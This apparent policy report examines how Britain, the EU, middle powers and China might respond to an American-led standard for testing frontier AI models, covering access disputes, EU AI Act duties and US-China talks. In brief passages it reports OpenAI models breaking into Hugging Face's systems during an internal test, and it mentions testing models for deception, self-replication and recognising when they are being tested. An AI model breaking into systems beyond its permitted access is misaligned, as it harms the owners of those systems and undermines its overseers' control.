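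The dispute did not make the British government more deferential. Narayan planned to say in a speech the next day that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. Two weeks earlier, Trump had signed an accord with the companies that largely lets them do so.

The reversal allowed developers to share models with AISI but did not oblige them to. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), developers gained "greater latitude" to cooperate with Britain. AISI therefore still needs both the company's permission and Washington's tacit permission to test each American model. Britain lost Washington's permission for several weeks despite its close alliance with the United States and its well-funded institute, so smaller countries should expect no better treatment.

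In September AISI had a test method but no model to test, so a common method would not have helped it. It needed a promise of access, and getting one is the best reason for Britain to join an American-led scheme. Britain could make such a promise a condition of joining. A guaranteed ten days with every frontier model before release would probably be worth more to AISI than a seat on the drafting committee.

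But Washington had already promised a partnership between the two institutes in 2025, and a year later it asked companies to keep the British one waiting. So Britain also has good reason to prepare for another interruption. It can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, and it can test other models after release, though with their safeguards on. Parliament could go further by legally requiring companies to submit a model to AISI before selling it in Britain, but an American company facing a conflicting White House request might launch later in Britain instead.

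### Britain's own draft

Britain is trying to shape global AI standards without waiting for CAISI to write one. Burnham told the General Assembly that he wanted Britain to act as an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He argued that Britain is America's closest ally, has deep ties with the European Union, and works with China, India and Brazil.

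He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), published on 30 November, calls the intended agreement the "Manchester Compact" and gives it four aims:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
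- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and the Budget put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. (The government did not say how much of that is for testing.)

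If AISI publishes first, CAISI will have to respond to a British text, which is a better position for Britain than commenting on an American one. The four aims are still far from a test standard, because they leave open which experts would do the checking, what result would be too dangerous, and whether a check in one country would count in another.

The G20 also works by consensus, so the United States can block any proposal, and hours before Burnham spoke, Trump had rejected any global scheme to control AI. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs the support of both the United States and China. A compact that both of them sign would probably focus more on reporting incidents and sharing methods than on limits.

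Burnham's advisers give another reason for modest wording. He had AISI publish the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), in which its two directors briefed him on the growing risks. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI sees "significant limitations" in today's safety methods, and nobody can yet show reliably that they would hold up on stronger models. If so, governments have a strong reason to do the research together, but no one can yet show enough to justify certifying a model as safe.

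### The call of 21 September

On the day OpenAI asked for an American lead, a group of governments made a different appeal, drafted by Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had signed it at launch, including the president of the European Commission, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, and Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26 by 25 September. Neither the United States nor China had joined.

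The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

1. Companies should adopt open safety protocols that include mandatory pre-deployment testing, and should give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get trusted evaluations.
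3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

OpenAI could accept most of the second request. The first is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's assurance that the standards would involve no mandatory review before release, and the third would rely on an international institution rather than CAISI, which OpenAI favors. Still, the signatories didn't reject an American test method. A laboratory could use one to meet the first request, and an international institution could adopt it.

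The call commits its signatories to very little. It addresses the demand for mandatory testing to companies, which leaves open whether any government will require it by law. The commitment to "explore creating" an institution can be met by holding a few meetings. The text doesn't define the threshold a model would have to cross, and the stated consequence of crossing it is a meeting.

OpenAI wants institutes from ten countries to help write the standards. Five of those countries (Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore) signed at launch, publicly asking for something stronger than OpenAI proposed. The other five (Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea) did not sign at launch.

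The other five governments' absence from the list does not show that they support an American lead. Signatures kept arriving, and a government may be missing because its legal review is slow. Burnham asked for common global standards the next day, and a government that hopes to broker an agreement has some reason not to sign one side's text first. Britain has also held back before, when it joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of the 2025 Paris AI summit.

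### Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and India

| Country | Testing body | Legal approach | September call, at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute (2024) | A general AI bill died in January 2025 | Signed |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute (2024) | AI Promotion Act of 2025, without fines | Not listed |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute (2024) | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Not listed |
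| Singapore | AI Safety Institute (2024) | Voluntary frameworks | Signed |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute (announced November 2025) | Existing laws, under a plan of December 2025 | Signed |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute (2025) | Existing laws, under guidelines of November 2025 | Not listed |

All of these countries except India put their names to the Network's testing guide, which is the best evidence that they would accept an American contribution to testing methods.

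Japan and Singapore had earlier done something similar, each working with NIST on a "crosswalk", a document that matches parts of a national framework to NIST's framework for managing AI risk. A company that has followed one framework can then see how much of the other it has already covered. This lets a country stay close to American practice while keeping its own text. But these frameworks cover how companies manage risk, and matching two lists of good practices is much easier than agreeing on how to count a successful cyberattack.

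Japan's AI law fits well with voluntary standards. It lets the government investigate, advise and publicise, but it contains no fines, so adopting an American test would require little legal change. In October 2025 Japan also agreed to a partnership between its AI Safety Institute and CAISI on measuring AI models. But Japan started the Hiroshima Process, under which the G7 wrote a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and it would probably expect to help write any replacement.

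South Korea has a binding AI law but no settled test. The AI Basic Act and its decree require developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report to the government. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing any.

The threshold is based on the computation used to train a model, rather than on its capabilities. If training efficiency is rising as fast as IFP thinks it may be, a model trained next year could match one just above the limit today but use too little computation to fall under the duty. A good common test could therefore help Seoul identify which smaller models deserve attention. South Korea could adopt the American method without changing the legal duty. It agreed to cooperate with CAISI in the same week that Japan did.

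Singapore has tried hardest to keep all countries involved. Its institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, works with American bodies. In late 2024 the government ran a red-teaming exercise in which participants from nine Asian countries, including China and India, looked for cultural biases that tests in English tend to miss. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong then signed the September call. Singapore presents itself as neutral, so it has little to gain from a standard that only one bloc accepts.

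Canada and Australia, both close American allies, also signed. Neither has a general AI law, and their institutes are small. Canada's (also abbreviated CAISI) started with C$50 million over five years, and Australia's with about A$30 million. Canada's signature in September fits a policy that Prime Minister Mark Carney described at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. He said that middle powers had to act together, and that Canada was working on AI with other democracies so that it would not have to choose between dominant powers and giant technology companies.

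India has the least reason to adopt a finished American standard. Its institute works through a group of universities, and its guidelines favour governing AI with existing laws and tools suited to Indian conditions. Safeguards that work in English may fail in Tamil or Bengali, so a test written for American users could miss the failures that matter most in India. The Indian government will probably welcome Kratsios' statement that AI governance must be local, but that is also an argument against an American test.

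### Adopt, co-write, duplicate or pool

A middle power could adopt the American standard, help write it, build tests of its own, or share a testing body with other countries. It can also combine these options, for example by using the American testing method while keeping its own testers.

Adopting the American standard is the easiest choice. Japan and South Korea lean towards adopting its testing methods, given their partnerships with CAISI and their place in the Network. They are much less likely to adopt an American threshold.

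Britain and Singapore lean towards co-writing the standard. Britain can contribute its testers and Singapore its connections in Asia, and both want a text that more than one bloc will use. OpenAI's plan nominally offers them this role.

Duplicating a full American testing programme is expensive. AISI already does much of this work, and India is likely to want its own tests for its own languages. But a national laboratory, however good, cannot test a model that the developer withholds, which weakens the argument for duplication based on the September dispute.

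Canada and Australia have the most to gain from pooling, and their signatures suggest some interest in it. AISI's funding is a little under $90 million a year, going by the comparison with CAISI's. The Canadian institute's starting budget is about US$7 million a year, or about a twelfth of that. Pooling would also help with access, because a developer can ignore one small country's request more easily than a joint request from 26, particularly if they all make a test result a condition of government contracts. But it would increase the risk of theft, since more people would have access to an unreleased model.

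Burnham's offer to open AISI to other countries is probably the quickest way to try this. They could send staff and money to an institute that already has tests and working relationships with the developers, without first agreeing on a new treaty. But they would have to accept a British director and the risk that the next dispute between Britain and the United States would interrupt their access too.

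## How European Union law would treat an American standard

Most countries would decide as a matter of policy whether to use an American test standard. The European Union has a binding law on frontier models, the AI Act of 2024, so its officials would have to determine how far an American test counts under that law. The Act also applies to American developers, because Article 2 covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

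### Which models the strict rules cover

The Act places its strictest duties for AI models on those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm in the EU that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Steptoe, another law firm, describes two ways a model can enter this category. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

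The 10^25 threshold is a tenth of South Korea's. It creates only a presumption of systemic risk, so a developer that notifies the Commission of a model above it can argue that the model is an exception.

Under Executive Order 14409, the United States classifies models by a secret threshold on a cyber benchmark, while the EU's presumption rests on a public threshold of 10^25 operations used in training. Suppose a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations is very good at breaking into networks. The NSA could class it as a "covered frontier model" even though the EU's presumption doesn't apply to it. The Commission could still designate the model, and test results are among the criteria, so an American evaluation could bring it under the strict European rules. A low score could also help the developer of a model above 10^25 contest the presumption.

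### What Article 55 and the Code require

The developer of a model with systemic risk has four duties under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*:

1. Evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes attacking it in tests.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
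4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The article doesn't name any protocol, so an American standard could supply one. For now, a developer can show that it meets these duties by following a code of practice. Otherwise, it has to convince the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

The European Commission released the current Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

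That chapter is much more specific than Article 55. It singles out four kinds of risk. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, the chapter also requires developers to elicit a model's capabilities using methods that are at least state of the art and match what a likely attacker could do. A test that stopped at one million tokens per attempt would fall short if such an attacker could use 100 million.

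Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators assess the model. According to the Future of Life Institute, this doesn't apply if the developer has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators need relevant expertise and strict security. The developer gives them adequate access, which can include the model's internal workings and the versions with the fewest safeguards.

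The Code is still vague about access, where testers most need detail. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. The paper adds that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time.

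Each company also sets its own risk levels under the Code. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the AI Office therefore enforces definitions it has little power over. Developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose that these are choices. So even the EU, which has a binding law, has no common threshold for dangerous capabilities.

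### The AI Office's powers

The EU amended the Act days before enforcement began, through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI for hiring or in medical devices, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It did not postpone enforcement against developers of frontier models.

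| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties for newer models |
| 10 August 2026 | Detailed rules on Commission evaluations and fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Enforcement for models already on sale before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring |
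| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

(The extra year for older models appears in Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.)

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, order the developer to reduce risks, and have the model restricted or withdrawn. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web that blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own".

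According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can run an evaluation if it lacks the information to judge whether a developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The European Commission can demand broader access than AISI or CAISI can. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand access to the model's weights, its source code and everything the company's employees can reach. It can also make the company switch off its logs so that the company can't watch the test. If the danger is urgent and there is initial evidence of a breach, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

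Developers still don't need the AI Office's approval to release a model, so this is not a licensing system. But the office is in a much stronger position than Britain was in September, when AISI could only lobby for access. The EU was in a similar position to Britain's before the office's powers took effect, and it sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026.

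The AI Office has few people to use these powers. McNeil (2026) counted 38 on the enforcement team in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. The Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which are talks with developers about their tests and safeguards, and it keeps its formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, an incident that the *New York Times* found fell into a "murky area" for enforcement (cited in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). This exclusion would also make it hard for the AI Office to measure progress towards RSI if a company never sold the models that did its research.

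### An American report reaches Brussels

Suppose an American developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. CAISI tests it before release and reports that the model took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts and gave little help with biological or chemical weapons. The developer sends the report to the AI Office.

The developer could most easily use the report by putting CAISI's findings beside its own in the model's technical documentation. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires this documentation to include the model's evaluation results.

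The report could also help show that the developer had met its duty to evaluate the model under Article 55. Its value would depend on how much CAISI disclosed. The AI Office would learn very little from a score of "3 out of 10" alone, but it could judge whether the test was state of the art if the report also gave the number of attempts, the token budget, the elicitation method and the state of the safeguards.

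CAISI's report might be most useful as the outside evaluation that the Code requires. CAISI has the expertise and is used to handling secrets, and the conditions in the Future of Life Institute's summary do not exclude a foreign government body. A company that hasn't signed the Code could instead use the report as part of its case for compliance.

Even with the report, the developer would still need evidence on loss of control and harmful manipulation, because CAISI focuses on cyber, biological and chemical risks. It would also still have to reduce the risks, report incidents and secure the model. European rules set no threshold for judging whether a result of 3 out of 10 is acceptable, so the developer would have to compare the result with its own risk levels and defend its conclusion. The report would also become less useful over time, because the version of the model on sale six months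 later may behave differently. The safety chapter, in a copy of the European Commission (2025) text, treats evaluation as continuing throughout a model's life.

The AI Office could also still test the model itself, even if CAISI's report were thorough. The report might give the office enough information to judge compliance, which would remove one reason for an evaluation, but the office could still investigate a systemic risk.

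The Commission can appoint independent experts to do that evaluation, but it has to consider any contract between an expert and a developer over at least the previous twelve months. The testing agreements with developers that give CAISI access would count against it, but they wouldn't automatically disqualify it.

The Commission would decide all this. It has exclusive competence over general-purpose models, so a sympathetic national authority in Dublin or Warsaw couldn't accept the report on the EU's behalf. The Commission has published guidelines on how it reads the Act, but its *General FAQ* states that these are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

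If the AI Office asked for detailed results that Washington had classified, the developer might break American law by handing them over and risk a European fine by refusing. EU law requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, but that doesn't give its staff American security clearances. The EU and the United States have had an agreement on protecting classified information since 2007, but it doesn't oblige either of them to share any. An American standard would avoid much of this conflict if it let CAISI write a full report that foreign regulators could read.

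### How an American text could gain legal force

A harmonised standard, which the Commission requests to support an EU law, would give a developer more certainty than the Code. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The Digital Omnibus spells out that the Code doesn't create this presumption. Following the Code is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but the AI Office can examine a signatory without having to overcome a presumption in its favour.

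Neither NIST nor CAISI can write a harmonised standard, but an American text could become one:

1. NIST submits a draft on testing to ISO and IEC, as it plans to do through its Zero Drafts project.
2. The national standards bodies amend and approve it.
3. CEN and CENELEC adopt the result as a European standard, possibly with further changes.
4. The Commission, having requested such a standard, checks it against the Act and publishes a reference to it.

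The ISO process alone typically takes about three years, so a draft submitted in 2027 would probably have no legal effect before 2030. Europe's record gives little reason to expect faster progress, since late standards were a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, called for more openness about how European AI standards are written. A text first drafted in Washington, with comments from AI companies, would invite questions about who had shaped it.

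An American method could affect companies much sooner without formal adoption, because both Article 55 and the Code refer to the state of the art. If CAISI, AISI and most of the Network's other members began to give a model at least 100 million tokens for each attempt at a cyber task, a developer that gave it five million would have trouble persuading the AI Office that its test was state of the art. Departing from the American method would be risky even though nobody had made it compulsory. The Commission could strengthen this effect by citing the method in a revised Code.

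### Why Article 39 doesn't help

*Article 39* of the AI Act allows assessment bodies in a non-EU country that has an agreement with the EU to do the work of "notified bodies". These are organisations that EU governments approve to check certain products before sale.

Notified bodies check high-risk AI systems, and Article 39 is in the AI Act's chapter on those systems. The rules for frontier models are in a separate chapter that has neither notified bodies nor certificates. An agreement under Article 39 could therefore let an American laboratory assess an AI medical device for the European market, but not certify GPT-6 Astra. Even if the device ran on Astra, the AI Office would remain responsible for overseeing the model.

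Recital 127, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* prints beside the article it explains, supports mutual recognition of assessment results in line with the EU's World Trade Organization commitments. The EU and the United States already recognise some of each other's certificates for other goods. For frontier models, though, the EU would probably have to amend the Act before it could accept an American certificate in place of its own assessment.

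### Brussels, the national capitals and Washington

The Commission has continued to seek a global agreement despite American opposition. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, promised in the autumn that it would, and called for closer cooperation between national AI safety organisations. By November the EU was raising the subject in the G7, the G20 and the UN. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw an opening to raise global AI governance with American lawmakers, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

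These statements concern a political agreement, not a test method from CAISI. They leave room for American testers to contribute a great deal, but they don't suggest the Commission would accept American control. Virkkunen also seems to think Europe's position will strengthen with time. In September she said the United States was reaching the same protections through its courts and state laws (Stan (2026), in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*).

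The member states have taken different positions. Germany signed the September call at launch, but France did not. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. These teams would let the AI Office see unreleased models for itself and rely less on CAISI, but the most important laboratories are in California, and the current White House seems unlikely to welcome the teams.

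American pressure may make the Commission cautious. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a different digital law, Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke the same response. That risk gives the Commission a reason to favor an American test method. Washington would find it harder to call a decision discriminatory if the AI Office had used CAISI's own procedure to reach it.

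Officials in Brussels also strongly want to depend less on American technology, a goal European politicians call technological sovereignty. Virkkunen's job title includes the word "sovereignty". On 30 November the EU's envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, warned that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Earlier that month he had outlined a forthcoming blueprint for an industrial AI strategy to the AI Board, according to Uuk. The case for such plans had grown stronger in June, when an American letter to Anthropic cut off European users of Fable 5 without warning.

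The EU could also seek sovereignty over testing. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups and several researchers pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results and the amount of computing used. With that capacity, the AI Office could still use an American testing method and check American results itself.

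### The EU as rival or partner

The EU looks like a rival standard-setter because it has a binding law, a detailed Code that most leading developers have signed, and a market of about 450 million people. When the Code appeared, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that it might indicate which practices would shape global expectations. Companies often prefer one internal procedure to several, so they may apply the European one everywhere. OpenAI's plan could encourage the rivalry by leaving the AI Office out of the drafting.

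But the Code can't compete with a detailed test standard, because it doesn't contain one. It calls for good testing but lets developers choose the test, the threshold and much of the access testers get. The Commission was also undecided about tightening regulation in September, according to the *New York Times*, partly because of the cost to Europe if other countries didn't follow.

The EU could instead give a voluntary American standard legal effect. Its law calls for "standardised protocols", and American testers are well placed to supply them. The EU has already endorsed the Network's NIST-based guide. No US federal law requires a frontier developer to use any particular test, so a company could ignore CAISI's method at home. But if its own test was too weak, the EU could fine it up to 3% of its turnover.

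Partnership seems the more likely outcome for test methods, because the AI Office has only about 40 people working on AI safety and would gain a lot from a good procedure it didn't have to write. The Commission can't let an American agency decide thresholds, because the Act makes the Commission responsible for risks to Europeans. It could use CAISI's results as evidence but, for the same reason, would be unlikely to promise in advance to accept them.

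Partnership on methods is awkward for Washington because the administration wants standards that bind nobody, and the more precise and public a CAISI standard is, the more easily the AI Office can hold American companies to it. Officials who noticed this might prefer a vague or classified standard, but neither would be much use under Article 55. The Commission would also be taking a risk, since the White House could have CAISI weaken the method after European enforcement came to rely on it. The Commission could limit that risk by using a specific published version, and if the AI Office helped draft the standard, it would have some warning of changes to the next version.

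## How China responds, and what is being built at the United Nations

China could follow an American test standard, exchange methods with the United States as an equal, or build its own system and invite other countries to join. In 2026 Chinese officials discussed AI risks with Washington while continuing to build their own system at home and abroad. They are very unlikely to adopt a text just because CAISI wrote it, but they might accept much of the same content from a body in which China has a vote.

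### From an incident alert to "minimum guardrails"

The talks began with a shared fear that "non-state" actors, such as criminals and terrorists, would exploit the most powerful models. During the Beijing summit in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to prevent this (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

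On 20 September, the day before OpenAI published its proposal, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) was a single sentence: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks did not cover chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

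China accepted within a week. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. Neither sets rules for developers. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese version calls it AI, so agreeing on shared testing terms may take time.

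Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Officials will have to define them, and that definition would itself be a small standard, with a threshold for using the channel. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, for example, both companies were American, and Washington might have seen no reason to tell Beijing. It probably would have seen one if the systems had belonged to Alibaba. But a rule based only on who was harmed would not cover a model that escaped its developer's control without damaging anything abroad.

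On 10 November, Bessent made the statement most relevant to testing. He expected the two countries to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange treats China as an equal, which Beijing should like. But Bessent was stating only the US expectation, and exchanging practices commits neither government to using the other's method, let alone accepting its results.

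Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed on the value of "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This was still a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add any guardrails. But on the day of the meeting he also rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

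In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account does not mention guardrails or testing, so the claim that the two leaders agreed on minimum guardrails rests mainly on Trump's interview.

The next day Bessent described a more definite outcome, but on military AI. He told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither government had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The understanding extends one that Xi reached with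 President Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither understanding requires anyone to test AI capabilities.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri wants China and the United States to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, "What Should the China-US AI Dialogue Discuss Next?", Caixin, 2026). His reason is that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the obstacle in the United States is an idea that has become government policy.

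### Chips and test results

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the military understanding. That is plausible, because each country is safer if the other keeps humans in charge of its weapons.

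A Chinese laboratory could have good reason to keep its test results secret or to run a weaker test. Suppose it reported that its unreleased model had taken over The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network, in eight of ten attempts. American officials would learn that chip controls had not held China back as much as they hoped, and might tighten them further. Such a result could also become an argument against buying Chinese products, since Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that attackers use them.

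Sharing a test method reveals much less. If Chinese testers explained how they count successes or check whether a model can tell it is being tested, American officials would learn little about any particular model. The two governments could therefore exchange methods while keeping most of their results private.

Even that exchange depends on the wider relationship. The Treasury has led the AI talks alongside trade negotiations, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the September agreements as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to the Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Regular meetings between testers would help,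 because a dispute over soybeans or chips would be less likely to end them.

### China's tests before release

China already does what Abiri recommends, though mostly for different risks. Since August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion in mainland China has had to assess the service's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The company applies to a local office, which passes the application to the national office. In practice, registration works much like a licence. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

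The tests come from a standards committee known as TC260, which handles cybersecurity. In February 2024 it published detailed requirements covering 31 risks, and a national standard with a similar approach replaced them in November 2025. The 2024 text set these minimum checks:

| What the developer checks | Smallest sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
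| Answers to a broad set of test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

China therefore has a public method and threshold for deciding whether a service can launch, while the Network has agreed on no such threshold. The last row is also sensible, because a model that refused everything would otherwise easily pass the refusal test.

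But these tests measure a product's behaviour, not its most dangerous capabilities. The 31 risks include discrimination, privacy violations and, prominently, content that offends "core socialist values". A 95% threshold may be adequate for rude or politically awkward answers, but it is far too low for help with a biological weapon. If each attempt at a forbidden request has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95^20).

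The Chinese test's political content also gives other countries a reason not to copy it. The Kenyan or Indonesian government could use the sampling procedure with its own questions, but it would have little reason to care whether a model respects the Chinese Communist Party's line.

The registration rules may not cover model weights that a developer publishes for foreigners to download, even if the developer has registered its own chatbot in China. The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to that public.

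### Frontier risks in Chinese testing

Chinese institutions have also begun to study the dangers that worry AISI and CAISI. TC260 issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The second version, issued a year later, covers loss of human control, the misuse of AI for weapons and the risks of open-weight models. It suggests grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. The framework is voluntary, though, and doesn't specify a test or a score for any of these dangers.

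In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. For each danger, the framework sets a "yellow line" that gives early warning and a "red line" that no model should cross. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. Some models crossed yellow lines, but none crossed a red one.

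Those results are too old to describe the models of late 2026, but they are still good evidence that Chinese and American testers would have something to exchange, because the list of dangers is similar to OpenAI's and AISI's. The two lines could also help in a negotiation, because governments that can't agree on when to stop a release might agree on a lower level at which a developer should run more tests.

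It is less clear which Chinese body would take part. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched around the Paris summit in February 2025, presents itself as the counterpart of foreign AI safety institutes, but it is a network of institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, rather than a single government laboratory like AISI. Its researchers could discuss methods with CAISI, but they don't control model releases. The Cyberspace Administration does control them, but it is also China's internet censor, and American developers would be reluctant to let it test their unreleased models.

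### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China also wants to influence who makes the rules. At a conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, and Beijing published a 13-point action plan for global AI governance. President Xi Jinping promoted the organisation at a summit in South Korea that autumn. In its proposal, China stresses sharing technology and helping developing countries use it, and treats safety as one aim among many.

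China's differences with Washington seemed to be growing in mid-2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a background guide for a dialogue on 23 July. The September agreements narrowed the gap a little by giving the two governments a place to talk, but neither dropped its own approach. Caixin reported that Xi again called for deeper cooperation on AI at the November summit in Shenzhen.

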